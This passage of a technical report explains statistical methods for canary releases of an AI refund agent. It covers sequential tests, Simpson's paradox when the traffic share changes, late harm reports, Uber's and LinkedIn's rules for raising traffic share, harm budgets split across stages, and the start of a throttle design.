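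Lindon and colleagues criticised Uber's test because it compares only averages. A new version can leave the average waiting time unchanged while making a few customers wait far longer. Their test at Netflix compares the whole distribution. In canaries of ordinary software, it took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in video start-up delay and about 11 seconds to detect a drop in successful starts. They estimate that the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The refund agent's operator could use such a test on refund amounts, where a few huge payments matter more than the average.

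Lindon and colleagues also provide a rule for ending the canary when any remaining difference is too small to matter. This rule would be a poor test for rare harm, because their formula requires about nine million runs in each group to guarantee that conclusion for a difference of 0.4 percentage points at α = 0.01.

When the same customer has repeated runs, Lindon's 2026 method is an alternative to the jackknife. It treats all the results from one customer as a single cluster, makes no assumption about how those results are related, and can test several metrics together. But its general version is only approximately valid, and only with many clusters, so an operator with a handful of harmful runs can't rely on it.

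*AdapBench* (2026) returns to explicit betting to detect changes in software performance before release. It bets against a range of possible averages at once, rejects an average when the bets against it win enough, and reports a change when all the remaining averages lie outside a 3% band. Betting tests suit rare harm because they don't require averages to be normally distributed.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses the shortage of reliable labels by combining a few human labels with many from another model. In a trial on a small question-answering model, where the prompts became harder partway through, combining the labels shortened the average time to an alarm while keeping false alarms below the 15% target. A refund operator could combine human review with an AI judge in the same way. However, the trial had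 no control group and no tool use, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

### When the share changes during the test

Now suppose the candidate and the incumbent are equally safe, but a wave of difficult claims raises both harm rates from 0.1% on the first day to 0.5% on the second. Meanwhile, the operator raises the canary share from 1% to 50%.

| | Candidate runs | Candidate harm | Incumbent runs | Incumbent harm |
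|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 1,000 | 1 | 99,000 | 99 |
| Day two | 50,000 | 250 | 50,000 | 250 |
| Both days | 51,000 | 251 (0.49%) | 149,000 | 349 (0.23%) |

In the pooled figures, the candidate looks about twice as harmful as the incumbent only because nearly all of its runs took place on the bad day. Pooling can also make a more harmful candidate look safer, which is more dangerous. If the incumbent's rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1% while the share rises, and the candidate is twice as harmful on both days, the pooled rates are 0.22% for the candidate and 0.37% for the incumbent. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

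*Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* reports that Microsoft's experimenters found it easy to pick the wrong winner in this way when they increased traffic gradually. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a digital marketing algorithm that kept moving traffic towards the message with the better running average. That average contradicted the daily comparisons, so the algorithm sent more traffic to the wrong message, which distorted the average further. An automatic throttle that uses pooled results could fall into the same cycle.

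Zhao and colleagues avoid the paradox by keeping the control group the same size as the candidate's group. When the candidate has 1% of users, so does the control group, and the other 98% stay out of the comparison. Both groups then have the same mix of good and bad days. This method is simple but wastes evidence, because a 1% control group would have only about one harmful run a day.

An operator can keep all the incumbent runs by comparing the versions within each period. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, do this by counting only the bad events. If both versions are equally harmful, the next harmful run comes from the candidate with probability f, whether the day is good or bad. If the candidate is r times as harmful, that probability is

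fr / (fr + 1 − f)

For the bad refund agent, r is 5, so at a 1% share the probability rises from 1% to 4.8%. The operator can again make fair bets. Each harmful candidate run multiplies the money by 5/(1 + 4f), and each harmful incumbent run multiplies it by 1/(1 + 4f). These multipliers are 4.81 and 0.96 at a 1% share, and 1.67 and 0.33 at a 50% share.

Lindon and Malek assume a fixed share. But the bets remain fair when the share changes, even in response to earlier results, if each bet uses the share that applied when the run started. The operator also has to process runs in the order they happened and wait equally long for reports on both versions.

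This protection requires few extra runs at a small share. At 1%, the count test needs about 1,160 candidate runs on average, compared with 1,140 for Wald's test, which assumes a known and constant incumbent rate. In the example above, the day-two rate of 0.5% would trigger a false alarm from Wald's test within about half an hour. At a 50% share, or with a control group the same size as the candidate's group, the count test needs about 3,160 candidate runs. This calculation assumes that the operator guesses the value of r correctly. Lindon and Malek's version averages over many values and needs somewhat more runs. At Netflix, their version detected a bug affecting about 60% of devices in less than a second.

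Late reports can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the candidate is five times as harmful as the incumbent, whose rate stays at 0.1%, and every report takes a day to arrive. At the end of day two, the operator has reports of five harmful candidate runs and 99 harmful incumbent runs, all from day one. Dividing each count by that version's total runs over both days gives 0.01% for the candidate and 0.07% for the incumbent, so the candidate looks almost seven times safer.

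*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in canaries of retrained prediction models by ending every comparison that needs labels at the latest point for which labels have arrived. Comparisons that need no labels can run up to the present. For the refund agent, this means comparing harm only for day one, but checking for failed tool calls immediately.

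If the candidate changes how soon harm is reported, a common cut-off isn't enough. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates how many events would have been reported by now if one version had handled everything. It counts each reported event as 1 divided by the probability that its version would get that case. In the example above, the candidate's five harmful runs count as 500, because it had a 1% share when they happened, and the incumbent's 99 count as 100, so the fivefold difference reappears.

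The method needs many events, because one harmful run at a 1% share changes the estimate by 100. It also assumes independent assignments, so it more clearly suits a fixed schedule than a throttle that reacts to results. Lindon and Kallus applied it to a canary test of ordinary software, with half the devices on each version, and detected an increase in memory crashes almost immediately.

All these comparisons assume that the router applies the intended share and that every run is recorded. If the candidate crashes before it writes a log, its worst runs may be missing from the data. Lindon and Malek recommend monitoring the split with the same kind of sequential test. At a 1% share, recording 900 candidate runs in a day instead of about 1,000 would be strong evidence of a fault in the router or the logs.

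### Several metrics at once

A refund operator might watch wrong refunds, duplicate payments, complaints, failed tool calls and many other signals. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 1% level, a harmless candidate has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction is to divide the 1% among the metrics, as with customer segments. The division needn't be equal. The operator could give half of the 1% to wrong refunds and split the rest among the other 19 metrics. The test for wrong refunds would then need about 1,310 runs on average, compared with 1,870 under an equal split.

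Averaging the evidence is at least as fast as an equal split. Lindon notes that e-values, the single-check form of an e-process, can be averaged without any correction even when the metrics are related. With 20 metrics, the operator makes a separate bet on each and raises the alarm when the average reaches $100, or $2,000 in total. A single metric reaching $2,000 is enough, as it is under an equal split, but so are two metrics at $1,000 each. The alarm doesn't show which metric is at fault, so staff have to look at the individual scores.

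Davidovič and Beyer describe a different solution in Google's canary system for ordinary software. The system can run dozens of checks and learns to ignore failures that usually occur during similar changes, on the assumption that bad behaviour is rare. This reduces false alarms, but if a team keeps retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the system eventually treats the fault as normal. An agent's operator shouldn't let a system learn to ignore wrong payments.

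Good results on one metric shouldn't cancel out harm on another. Lonkar requires an improvement on at least one main metric and sets a maximum decline for each protected metric. A refund agent that became faster but paid more wrong claims than the limit allows would fail.

### Stopping after a single severe event

Some events are so severe that a single one should stop the candidate. In Wald's test, the first harmful run only raises the money to about $5, so the candidate would continue even if that run had sent one customer's bank details to another. For such events the operator needs a hard stop, a rule that sets the canary share to zero after one case.

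Suppose the leak costs $100,000 and happens after 3,000 candidate runs. If there is a 10% chance that the candidate has a fault that causes a leak every 3,000 runs, running it for another day at a 1% share has an expected cost of about $3,300. Pausing a good candidate for a day costs $400 in the earlier example. The operator should therefore pause the candidate before investigating.

One event can also be strong statistical evidence that the candidate is less safe. If the incumbent leaks bank details once in ten million runs, an equally safe candidate has only a 0.03% chance of leaking them in its first 3,000 runs. But if the incumbent leaks them once in 100,000 runs, an equally safe candidate with half the traffic has a 39% chance each day of triggering the hard stop. The operator then needs to fix the incumbent too, since returning traffic to it won't prevent the next leak.

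Only some automatic triggers should stop a rollout immediately. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists both alerts about leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls as reasons for rollback. A confirmed leak justifies an immediate stop, but tool calls vary from day to day, so the operator should test them against the control group.

A hard stop also needs a reliable detector. An AI judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean runs would stop a harmless candidate after about 100 runs on average. A fixed rule, such as a check that a payment goes to the account that made the purchase, is better where one exists. Otherwise, the system can pause the candidate when a run is flagged, while a person checks the flag. Lonkar recommends specifying each mandatory check's input, what counts as a failure, who owns the check and what happens when it fails.

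Some monitors can intervene before the severe action happens. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which applies a sequential test within a single run. After each step, a second model scores the work so far, and the test calculates the ratio of how common such scores are in failed runs to how common they are in successful ones. If the ratio reaches 1/α, the monitor raises an alarm, and an operator could set it to interrupt the agent before a payment goes out. The test guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures, and the guarantee weakens when the operator has to estimate the ratio from past runs. With α at 1% and a 1% canary share, the refund agent's monitor would wrongly interrupt up to about ten runs a day, few enough for staff to finish by hand.

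## Rules for raising the share: by clock, by statistical power and by risk

A sequential test shows the operator when to stop a candidate, but the operator also needs a rule for when to increase its traffic and by how much. Uber and LinkedIn have published detailed rules of this kind, which they developed and tested on app features, not agents.

### Fixed schedules

The simplest rule raises the share on a fixed schedule. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule for app updates. The new version goes to 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, and the share rises to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next six days. The developer can pause the schedule for up to 30 days in total, but otherwise the share keeps rising. The schedule doesn't strictly limit exposure, because anyone can download the update manually.

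Vendors recommend similar schedules for agents. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies*, a training page, suggests 5% of traffic for 24 hours, then 25%, 50% and 100% over several days if quality holds up. Its sample program moves much faster. Every four hours, it runs the candidate on a fixed set of test tasks and adds 20 percentage points to the canary share if the scores are within 5% of the baseline. A candidate that always passes receives all the traffic after 20 hours.

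The bad refund agent could easily pass, because it lowers the proportion of harmless runs only from 99.9% to 99.5%. With two days for L and R, it would handle about 154,000 runs, about 770 of them harmful, before the operator could withdraw it in response to the first report.

A fixed schedule relies on each stage lasting long enough to reveal a fault. Zhao and colleagues warn that a monitor may raise no alert because the sample is too small. At a 1% share, the refund agent's candidate handles 1,000 runs on the first day. Even if every report arrived immediately, Wald's test would have about a 52% chance of raising no alarm about the bad candidate by the end of that day. If reports take a day or more, the operator has none by then, so the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the candidate is safe.

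The table applies two daily schedules from Uber's trials to the bad refund agent, using the average n* of 1,140 runs and two days for L and R.

| Schedule | Days until the candidate's traffic ends | Exposure in runs | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 3.1 | 3,140 | 16 |
| 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 3.0 | 27,400 | 137 |
| 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 3.0 | 31,700 | 159 |

Under both daily schedules, the candidate reaches its 1,140th run early on the second day. The share then rises to 20% and 50% while the operator is still waiting for reports and for the withdrawal to take effect. Raising the share ends the candidate's traffic only about three hours sooner but causes roughly nine or ten times as much harm.

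A clock can work if the stages are long enough. For a 90% chance of detecting the bad candidate, the operator needs 2,500 runs at each stage. If the operator then waits two days for the reports at each stage, the four stages take about 11 days instead of four. Most of the extra time is spent waiting for reports, so faster reports would shorten the schedule considerably.

AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting an agent's new behaviour at a 5–10% share and raising the share only when the signal is clean. This is better than raising it on a schedule alone, but the operator still has to decide how much data is needed to call the signal clean.

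### Uber's power rule

Zhao and colleagues compare a rule that raises the share on a daily schedule with two rules that use the results so far. All three run alongside Uber's mixture test, which can halt the rollout at any time.

The first alternative relies on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. The operator chooses the smallest increase worth detecting, d, and the acceptable probability of missing it, β. The number of runs needed in each group is about

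(0.35 − 0.79 ln β) × (v1 + v0)/d² × [ln(−2 ln α) − 2 ln α]

Here v1 and v0 are the variances of a single result in the two groups. The product of the last two factors approximates the average number of runs before detection. The first factor, which Zhao and colleagues fitted to simulations, raises that number to reach the required power.

For the refund agent, with d = 0.004, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the formula gives about 9,260 runs in each group. To collect them in one day, the operator has to give the candidate 9.3% of traffic.

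If the observed difference is larger than d, the rule uses it in place of d. Detecting a difference twice as large takes about a quarter of the runs, so the next stage would need about 2.3% of traffic. A candidate with worrying early results therefore gets less new traffic than one with normal results. The operator can also set a maximum size for each stage.

The power rule sets no limit on harm. In 9,260 runs, the bad refund agent would do harm about 46 times, and the formula would give the same share even if the operator couldn't tolerate that many.

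### Uber's risk rule

Uber's other alternative is to choose the largest next stage that keeps the probability of exceeding a set loss limit acceptably low. Zhao and colleagues derive this rule for a fall in a metric such as orders. The version below reverses the signs because an increase in the refund agent's metric is bad.

Let δ be the true increase in the rate of harm, n the candidate's total runs by the end of the next stage, and C the largest acceptable number of extra harmful runs. The rule requires

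Pr(nδ ≥ C, given the data) ≤ ρ

where ρ is the acceptable probability of reaching the limit.

The operator doesn't know δ, so the rule combines a prior estimate with the results. Suppose the candidate and the control group have each handled k runs, and the observed difference between their harm rates is D. Before the rollout, the operator expected an increase of δ0. Let v be the variance of a single result and w the variance of the operator's prior estimate of each version's rate. If all the distributions are normal, the updated estimate of δ has mean μ and standard deviation s, where

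μ = (δ0/w + kD/v) / (1/w + k/v)

s² = 2 / (1/w + k/v)

The mean is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed difference. As k grows, the observed difference counts for more and s shrinks.

The loss nδ reaches C when δ reaches C/n. A normally distributed δ exceeds μ + zs with probability ρ, where z is 1.28 if ρ is 10%. The requirement therefore holds when C/n is at least μ + zs. If μ + zs is positive, the largest permitted total is

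n = C / (μ + zs)

Subtracting the k runs already handled gives the size of the next stage.

Zhao and colleagues suggest setting C at d multiplied by the sample size from the power formula, so that the limit allows an adequate test. For the refund agent, this is 0.004 × 9,260, or about 37 extra harmful runs. The next table uses that limit with ρ = 10%, an expected increase of 0.1 percentage points, a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for each version's prior rate, and v = 0.001. The candidate handled 1,000 runs on its first day.

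| Reports after the first day | μ | s | Permitted total runs | Share on the second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful run in each group | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 20,800 | 19.8% |
| Five from the candidate, one from the control group | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 9,800 | 8.8% |
| None yet, so only the prior estimate counts | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 13,200 | 12.2% |

The last row shows why missing reports need separate treatment. If the program counts unreported runs as harmless, it finds no difference between the groups and sets the candidate's share at 19.8% instead of 12.2%. By the end of the second day, a bad candidate would have caused about 83 extra harmful runs, more than twice the limit.

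The formula also needs a special case for good candidates. When μ + zs is zero or negative, the probability that the candidate is any worse than the incumbent is at most ρ, and no stage can break the limit. Yet the formula in Uber's paper gives zero further runs in this case. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) handles it correctly by moving to a 50% share. Its method also spreads one budget across all stages.

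To get the next share, the operator divides the size of the next stage by the traffic expected during it. Zhao and colleagues intend the share never to fall, except to zero in a rollback, and never to exceed 50%. That gives

next share = min( max(current share, next stage / expected traffic), 50% )

The printed formula has min and max the wrong way round, so the share would jump to 50% at the first increase. Even with the corrected formula, if the candidate has used up its loss limit, the calculated next stage is zero but the share stays where it is until the mixture test raises an alarm. A throttle for an agent that moves money should be able to lower the share.

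An operator who tracks several metrics gets a recommended stage size for each. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the largest under the power rule, so that every metric gets enough data, and the smallest under the risk rule.

### Results of Uber's trials

Zhao and colleagues tested the power rule, the risk rule and two clocks on real and synthetic data. The real data covered one week of a harmless app feature, with a yes-or-no metric that averaged 0.7. For each rule, they split the users at random 200 times with no difference between the groups, and another 200 times with an artificial degradation averaging 5%. The mixture test ran every hour, and the share could rise once a day.

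These are the results on real data. The last column is for the harmless version and the others are for the degraded one.

| Rule | Hours to detection | Average sample before detection | Average loss | Tests over the loss limit | Hours to full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow clock (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 | 11,126 | 135 | 12% | 67 |
| Fast clock (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 | 10,981 | 141 | 22% | 63 |
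| Power rule | 54 | 9,282 | 124 | 14% | 60 |
| Risk rule | 44 | 9,438 | 127 | 12% | 52 |

Each rule detected at least 97% of the degraded versions and gave false alarms for at most 1.5% of the harmless ones. The risk rule was the fastest in both directions and broke the loss limit about 10% of the time, in line with its target.

However, the slow clock broke the limit no more often than the risk rule on real data, and half as often on synthetic data (5% compared with 10%). The risk rule's advantage was therefore speed at a similar level of risk. With 200 tests per rule, chance could easily explain the difference between 12% and 14%, but probably not the difference between 12% and 22%.

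The risk rule may also have had an unusually good prior estimate. Its prior mean and standard deviation were 0.05 and 0.02, the same figures Zhao and colleagues used to generate the artificial degradation. An operator with a real candidate wouldn't have that information. All the real-data tests also used the same week of the same feature, so they are weak evidence about other features.

The samples on the slow and fast clocks were almost equal, which fits the earlier model, where n* doesn't depend on how quickly runs arrive. This doesn't show that a faster schedule is equally safe, because L and R were very short in the trial. Each hour's results were available to the next hourly test, and the rollout ended as soon as that test detected the fault. With two days for L and R, the refund agent's exposure is about 16% higher on the fast clock than on the slow one, and both are far above the exposure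 at a constant 1% share.

Even with almost no delay, the fast clock exceeded the loss limit nearly twice as often, although the average losses were similar (135 and 141). An operator with a strict limit should therefore compare how often each schedule exceeds it, as well as the average loss.

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a time-based schedule for raising the share because it is simple, transparent and safe enough for most business uses. This advice is reasonable for app features that a company can switch off within an hour of a fault, but poor for an agent whose mistakes are discovered two days later.

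### LinkedIn's 50% stage

*SQR*, short for speed, quality and risk (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), describes LinkedIn's rules for raising the share in an experiment. LinkedIn's staff had been choosing their own schedules, which averaged four stages of about six days each. They often waited at small shares for statistically significant results that were unlikely to come.

The framework instead moves quickly to a 50% share, because that gives the most precise comparison. If U users take part and both groups have variance v, the variance of the difference between their averages is

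v/(fU) + v/((1 − f)U) = v / (U f(1 − f))

This is smallest at f = 50%. At 1% it is about 25 times as large, because the candidate's group is so small. If only 20% of users are available for the experiment, the best split gives each version 10% of all users.

LinkedIn uses the stages below 50% only to limit risk. The experiment then stays at 50% for at least a week, because a single day's data overrepresents heavy users and misses weekly patterns. One optional later phase raises the share in short steps to check that servers can handle the load, and another keeps a few users on the old version for a month or more to measure lasting effects.

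Xu and colleagues point out that a small share can cost more than a large one. Suppose a feature lowers revenue by 1%, which is too little to detect at a 10% share even after two weeks. Over those two weeks, the company loses as much revenue as it would in 1.4 days at full traffic. At a 50% share, it would detect the drop in two days and lose only as much as in one day at full traffic.

This argument is convincing for small, quickly measured effects on a busy website, but much less so for the refund agent. A 50% share produces evidence faster, but the count test needs almost three times as many candidate runs as at 1%, and the candidate handles 50 times as many runs during L and R. For an agent like this, the 50% stage is useful for measuring benefits after smaller stages have tested for harm.

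LinkedIn decides how fast to raise the canary share to 50% using a risk score, which is the product of the relative change in a metric, the fraction of users the feature can affect, and the canary share. For example, a 2% fall among half of users at a 10% share gives a score of 0.1%. The last two factors have minimum values, so a very harmful feature still scores as risky when it reaches very few people. A sequential test compares the score with a limit set by the metric's owner, and the system picks the largest acceptable share from 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

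LinkedIn allows up to a 20% chance of accepting a share that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of rejecting an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues justify the higher limit on the grounds that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. An operator whose reports take days should instead set the stricter limit on accepting a share that is too risky.

If the test is still undecided after seven days, LinkedIn's system treats the change as having no effect and recommends raising the share. This default is dangerous for small services. At a 1% share, an agent with 1,000 runs a day would give the candidate only 70 runs in a week. The bad refund agent has a 70% chance of doing no harm in those runs, in which case it would get more traffic.

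Xu and colleagues replayed their rules on 484 past experiments. Under the rules, 71% of the experiments would have reached a 50% share in about half the time they actually took. The other 29% scored as too risky, but the score treats large improvements and large declines alike, so many of these experiments were probably meant to change user behaviour. The replay did not measure how much harm the rules would have prevented.

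The replay also tested whether early recommendations would have stayed the same with more data. In 58% of the experiments, the system recommended raising the share after one day at 5% and would have done so again after seven days. Some of this agreement may come from the system's default, which is to recommend raising the share when seven days of data are inconclusive.

### Which assumptions fail for agents

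Sadeghian and colleagues note that canary research covers software that companies judge by user engagement or system metrics, and that few researchers have formally studied canaries for retrained prediction models when the data are shifting. Agents that take actions differ even more from the conditions in Uber's and LinkedIn's work.

The most important difference is the delay before some complaints arrive. Uber's and LinkedIn's rules treat the latest data as complete, and tools for agents can encourage the same mistake. AWS's *A/B testing*, the documentation for an agent-testing service, describes evaluators that score each session as it finishes. These scores can guide changes in tone or speed, but they can't reflect a complaint that arrives the following week.

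Human decisions add further delay. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) report in *Let Them Peek* that teams running ordinary product experiments at Meta often wait to check other metrics after a test has produced a recommendation. The test's guarantees hold only if the team acts immediately. For the refund agent, each hour of waiting at a 20% share adds about 830 candidate runs.

Uber's loss limit also counts all losses equally. That is reasonable for missed orders, but Gupta and colleagues warn that one mistaken action at a bank can cause a large loss. If the refund agent's operator allows 37 extra harmful runs and expects each to cost $50, the planned loss is $1,850. One wrong payment of $50,000 would far exceed that but count as only one of the 37 runs. The operator therefore needs either a separate limit on the size of each payment or a loss limit measured in money.

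The risk rule assumes normal distributions, as does the sample-size formula for Uber's mixture test, but normal distributions fit rare harm poorly. An operator could keep the rule and use distributions designed for counts of rare events instead.

The rules also use results from one stage to choose the next, which assumes that the candidate stays the same and is equally harmful at every share. Lonkar recommends treating each version of an agent that adapts during a canary as a new candidate, unless the operator has a separately justified method for continuous learning. If an agent adds to its memory every day, evidence from one stage then can't be used for the next. If a fault appears only when the payment system is busy, the risk rule will respond to a clean record at 1% by raising the share towards the level where the harm begins.

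## A throttle with a harm budget and late reports

Uber's risk rule allows the same probability of a large loss at every stage, so the total risk grows with the number of stages. In *Balance Risk and Reward*, the published version of *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov instead divide a single risk limit among all the stages. They designed their method for ordinary product features, and it needs changes before it can control an agent whose mistakes are discovered days later.

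### Dividing one budget among the stages

The operator fixes two numbers before the rollout. The harm budget, B, is the most extra harm the candidate may cause, compared with what the incumbent would have done in the same runs. The ruin probability, δ, is the highest acceptable chance of using up that budget. If H_t is the extra harm up to the end of stage t and T is the last stage, the requirement is

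Pr(H_T ≥ B) ≤ δ

The method rests on a decomposition theorem, which turns this requirement into a separate one for each stage. The operator gives each stage a tolerance Δ_t, chosen so that

1 − (1 − Δ_1)(1 − Δ_2)…(1 − Δ_T) ≤ δ

and then makes each stage small enough that

Pr(H_t ≥ B, given H_(t−1) < B and the data so far) ≤ Δ_t

If the data show that the budget is certainly gone, the next stage gets no runs. If some budget remains after one stage, the chance that some remains after the next is at least 1 − Δ_t. Multiplying these chances over all stages gives a chance of at least 1 − δ that some budget remains at the end.

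With δ = 5% and ten equal stages, each tolerance is 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.51%. If the operator doesn't know the number of stages in advance, Li and colleagues also give a schedule for an endless rollout, in which the tolerance shrinks with the square of the stage number. For δ = 5%, the first three tolerances are about 3.1%, 0.77% and 0.34%. The operator can also hold back part of the budget in the early stages.

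The theorem holds for any kind of harm, but choosing the size of a stage requires a statistical model. Li and colleagues assume normal distributions and update their estimates of both versions after each stage. Suppose the candidate has done harm S in M runs. Let a1 and a0 be the current estimates of average harm per run for the candidate and the incumbent, s1² and s0² the variances of those estimates, and v1 and v0 the variances of a single run. After a further stage of m runs, the extra harm has

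mean = S + a1 m − a0 (m + M)

variance = m² s1² + m v1 + (m + M)² s0² + (m + M) v0

The variance includes the last two terms because nobody can observe what the incumbent would have done in the candidate's runs, so even the harm already done is partly an estimate. The rule picks the largest m, up to half of the stage's traffic, for which the mean plus z standard deviations stays within B, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability Δ_t. Finding m only requires solving a quadratic equation, which is fast enough to do at every stage.

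### Simulated results and the LinkedIn comparison

Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in each of five settings, with ten stages of 500 people, a budget of 500 units of harm and a ruin probability of 5%. In the first four settings, the new version was worse by one unit per person. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of this effect, but a better version could hardly have used up the budget. If half the people at every stage had received the new version, it would have done five times the permitted harm.

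| Setting | Rollouts that used up the budget |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed outcomes | 1.22% |
| Each person's results under the two versions correlated | 1.52% |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 1.30% |
| Outcomes with frequent extreme values | 1.24% |
| New version gets worse at every stage | 18.28% |

The first four results are well under 5%, partly because the method replaces the exact probability with a simpler upper bound. The method also started from a very vague prior estimate, so its formula put only 13 of the 500 people in the first stage. But the outcomes in the yes-or-no setting occurred in 42% and 58% of cases, so that result is weak evidence of how the method would handle a harm that occurs in 0.1% of runs.

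In the last setting, the new version started harmless and became one unit worse with each stage. The method chose every stage from the results of earlier stages, when the version was less harmful, and the actual risk was more than three times the limit. The same would happen with an agent whose fault grows with its share of traffic.

Some simulated features started out harmful and later improved. Holding back budget or tolerance in the early stages sped up their rollout, because more was left when the features became good. A bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards whichever version looks better, overspent the budget on these features. Depending on one setting, it either started too fast or stayed too slow.

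Li and colleagues also compared their method with a six-stage release at LinkedIn. For privacy reasons they had only the average and variance for each version at each stage, so they simulated individual results from those figures, with a population scaled down by a factor of 10,000. The schedule LinkedIn's staff had chosen roughly matched the method's schedule for one rationed budget. This is weak evidence for the method, because the researchers tried several settings and one of them matched. The two versions' averages also differed by at most 0.3%, so the release did not test whether the method limits harm.

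### Counting runs without reports

The method assumes that every result from earlier stages is known when the next stage starts, but in the refund example, reports take up to two days. As with Uber's rule, counting unreported runs as harmless would let the share grow too fast.

Cancer researchers have the same problem when they look for the highest tolerable dose of a drug whose side effects appear late. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, warn that ignoring late side effects can lead to harmful doses, while waiting for every result prolongs the trial. They calculate that one trial, which took 75 weeks using partial results, would have taken 162 if it had waited for complete ones. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, describe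 a design that lets a trial continue with some results outstanding but suspends enrolment when more than half the patients at the current dose have no result yet.

A throttle for the refund agent can similarly count unreported runs against the harm budget. The version below was devised for this report, and nobody has tried it on a live agent. For simplicity, it counts all of the candidate's harmful runs, including those where the incumbent would also have caused harm, and treats the full two days of L and R as label delay.

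Before the rollout, the operator describes the candidate's unknown rate of harm with a Gamma distribution of shape 1 and rate 200. This prior has an average of 1/200, or 0.5%, and makes lower rates more likely than higher ones. After n reported runs, k of them harmful, the shape becomes 1 + k and the rate becomes 200 + n. The operator wants a 95% probability of at most five further harms. If none of the reported runs was harmful, the chance of six or more harms in u other runs is

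(u / (u + 200 + n))^6

This stays at or below 5% as long as u is at most about 1.544 × (200 + n). Because u counts both the runs awaiting reports and those that haven't started, the limit applies to their total. Each harm that staff confirm raises the estimated rate and reduces what remains of the budget of five.

| Reported runs | Harmful runs among them | Budget left | Cap on unreported plus new runs |
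|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 308 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 1,853 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 862 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 446 |

Suppose 1,000 runs have clean reports and another 1,000 await theirs. The cap on runs without reports is then 1,853, so only 853 more may start. If one of the reported runs was harmful, the cap falls to 862, which is less than the number already waiting, so no new run may start until more reports arrive. A program that did not count the waiting runs would start 1,853 new ones in the first case, raising the chance of more than five further harms from 5% to 12%. If it repeated the calculation every hour, it could start another 1,853 each time.

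A run can count as partly reported before its two days are over. In 33 of the 61 trials that Yin and colleagues reviewed for one popular design, a patient halfway through the observation period without side effects counted as half a result. The refund operator can choose a better fraction by using the usual timing of complaints. If 60% of complaints arrive within a day, a day-old run without one counts as 0.6 of a clean run and 0.4 of an unreported run. When the 1,000 waiting runs are all a day old, the operator can start 2,379 more runs instead of 853. But this relies on the candidate's complaints arriving as quickly as the incumbent's. If the candidate tells customers to allow a week for their refund, a day-old run without a complaint should still count as wholly unreported.

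### How label delay limits growth

The cap rises only when reports arrive. If every report is clean, each reported run allows 1.54 more, so the number of new runs can grow by a factor of about 2.54 from one label delay to the next. The table shows the fastest possible rollout of the refund agent, in which the program rechecks the cap with every report and all reports are clean.

| Days | Candidate runs that may start | Average share |
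|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 308 | 0.15% |
| 3–4 | 784 | 0.39% |
| 5–6 | 1,995 | 1.0% |
| 7–8 | 5,076 | 2.5% |
| 9–10 | 12,914 | 6.5% |
| 11–12 | 32,857 | 16% |
| 13–14 | 83,598 | 42% |

If labels took 30 days to arrive, each row would take a month, and the same absolute number of runs would give a perfect candidate a far smaller share of traffic. Extra staff or computing power could speed this up only by shortening the delay.

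No real candidate would keep a harm-free record. One that is as safe as the incumbent does harm in 0.1% of runs, so it has a 63% chance of at least one harmful run in its first 1,000 and uses up a budget of five after about 5,000 runs on average. A fixed budget of five therefore suits only the start of the rollout. At a 20% share, even the incumbent would do harm in an average of 40 runs over two days. The budget for that stage has to allow for those 40 runs plus chance variation, or the throttle will stop nearly every good candidate. Li and colleagues avoid this by counting only harm beyond what the incumbent would have done, but the operator then has to estimate that baseline. Counting all harm is simpler when the numbers are small.

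### Why each increase needs its own tolerance

The calculation above accepts a 5% risk of exceeding the harm budget each time the program raises the cap. If the program raises it at four reviews, the total risk can reach 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. At ten reviews it can reach 40%. A report to management that puts the risk at 5% would then be badly wrong, even though each calculation was correct.

At LinkedIn, Xu and colleagues use a sequential test that limits the risk from repeated checks, but their framework has no budget shared by all stages.

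The decomposition theorem also holds when reports are late, as long as each calculation includes the unreported runs. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten reviews, the operator has to use a tolerance of 0.51% at each one. The opening cap then falls from 308 runs to 141, and the cap after 1,000 clean reports falls from 1,853 to 851. If another 1,000 runs await reports, the operator can't start any more, whereas the 5% tolerance allowed 853 more.

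This makes the rollout much slower. The number of new runs can grow by a factor of only about 1.71 per label delay, so with a constant budget of five, a candidate with only clean reports would have less than 9% of traffic after 20 days. An operator who finds that too slow can use fewer reviews, accept a higher total risk or set larger budgets for the later stages. Any of these is better than allowing a 5% risk at each of ten reviews and reporting the total risk as 5%.

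### The full loop

The throttle below raises the share only at scheduled reviews, because each increase uses up some of the tolerance. It can lower the share at any time.

```
SET BEFORE THE ROLLOUT
  weight[c]      harm points for one harm of severity class c
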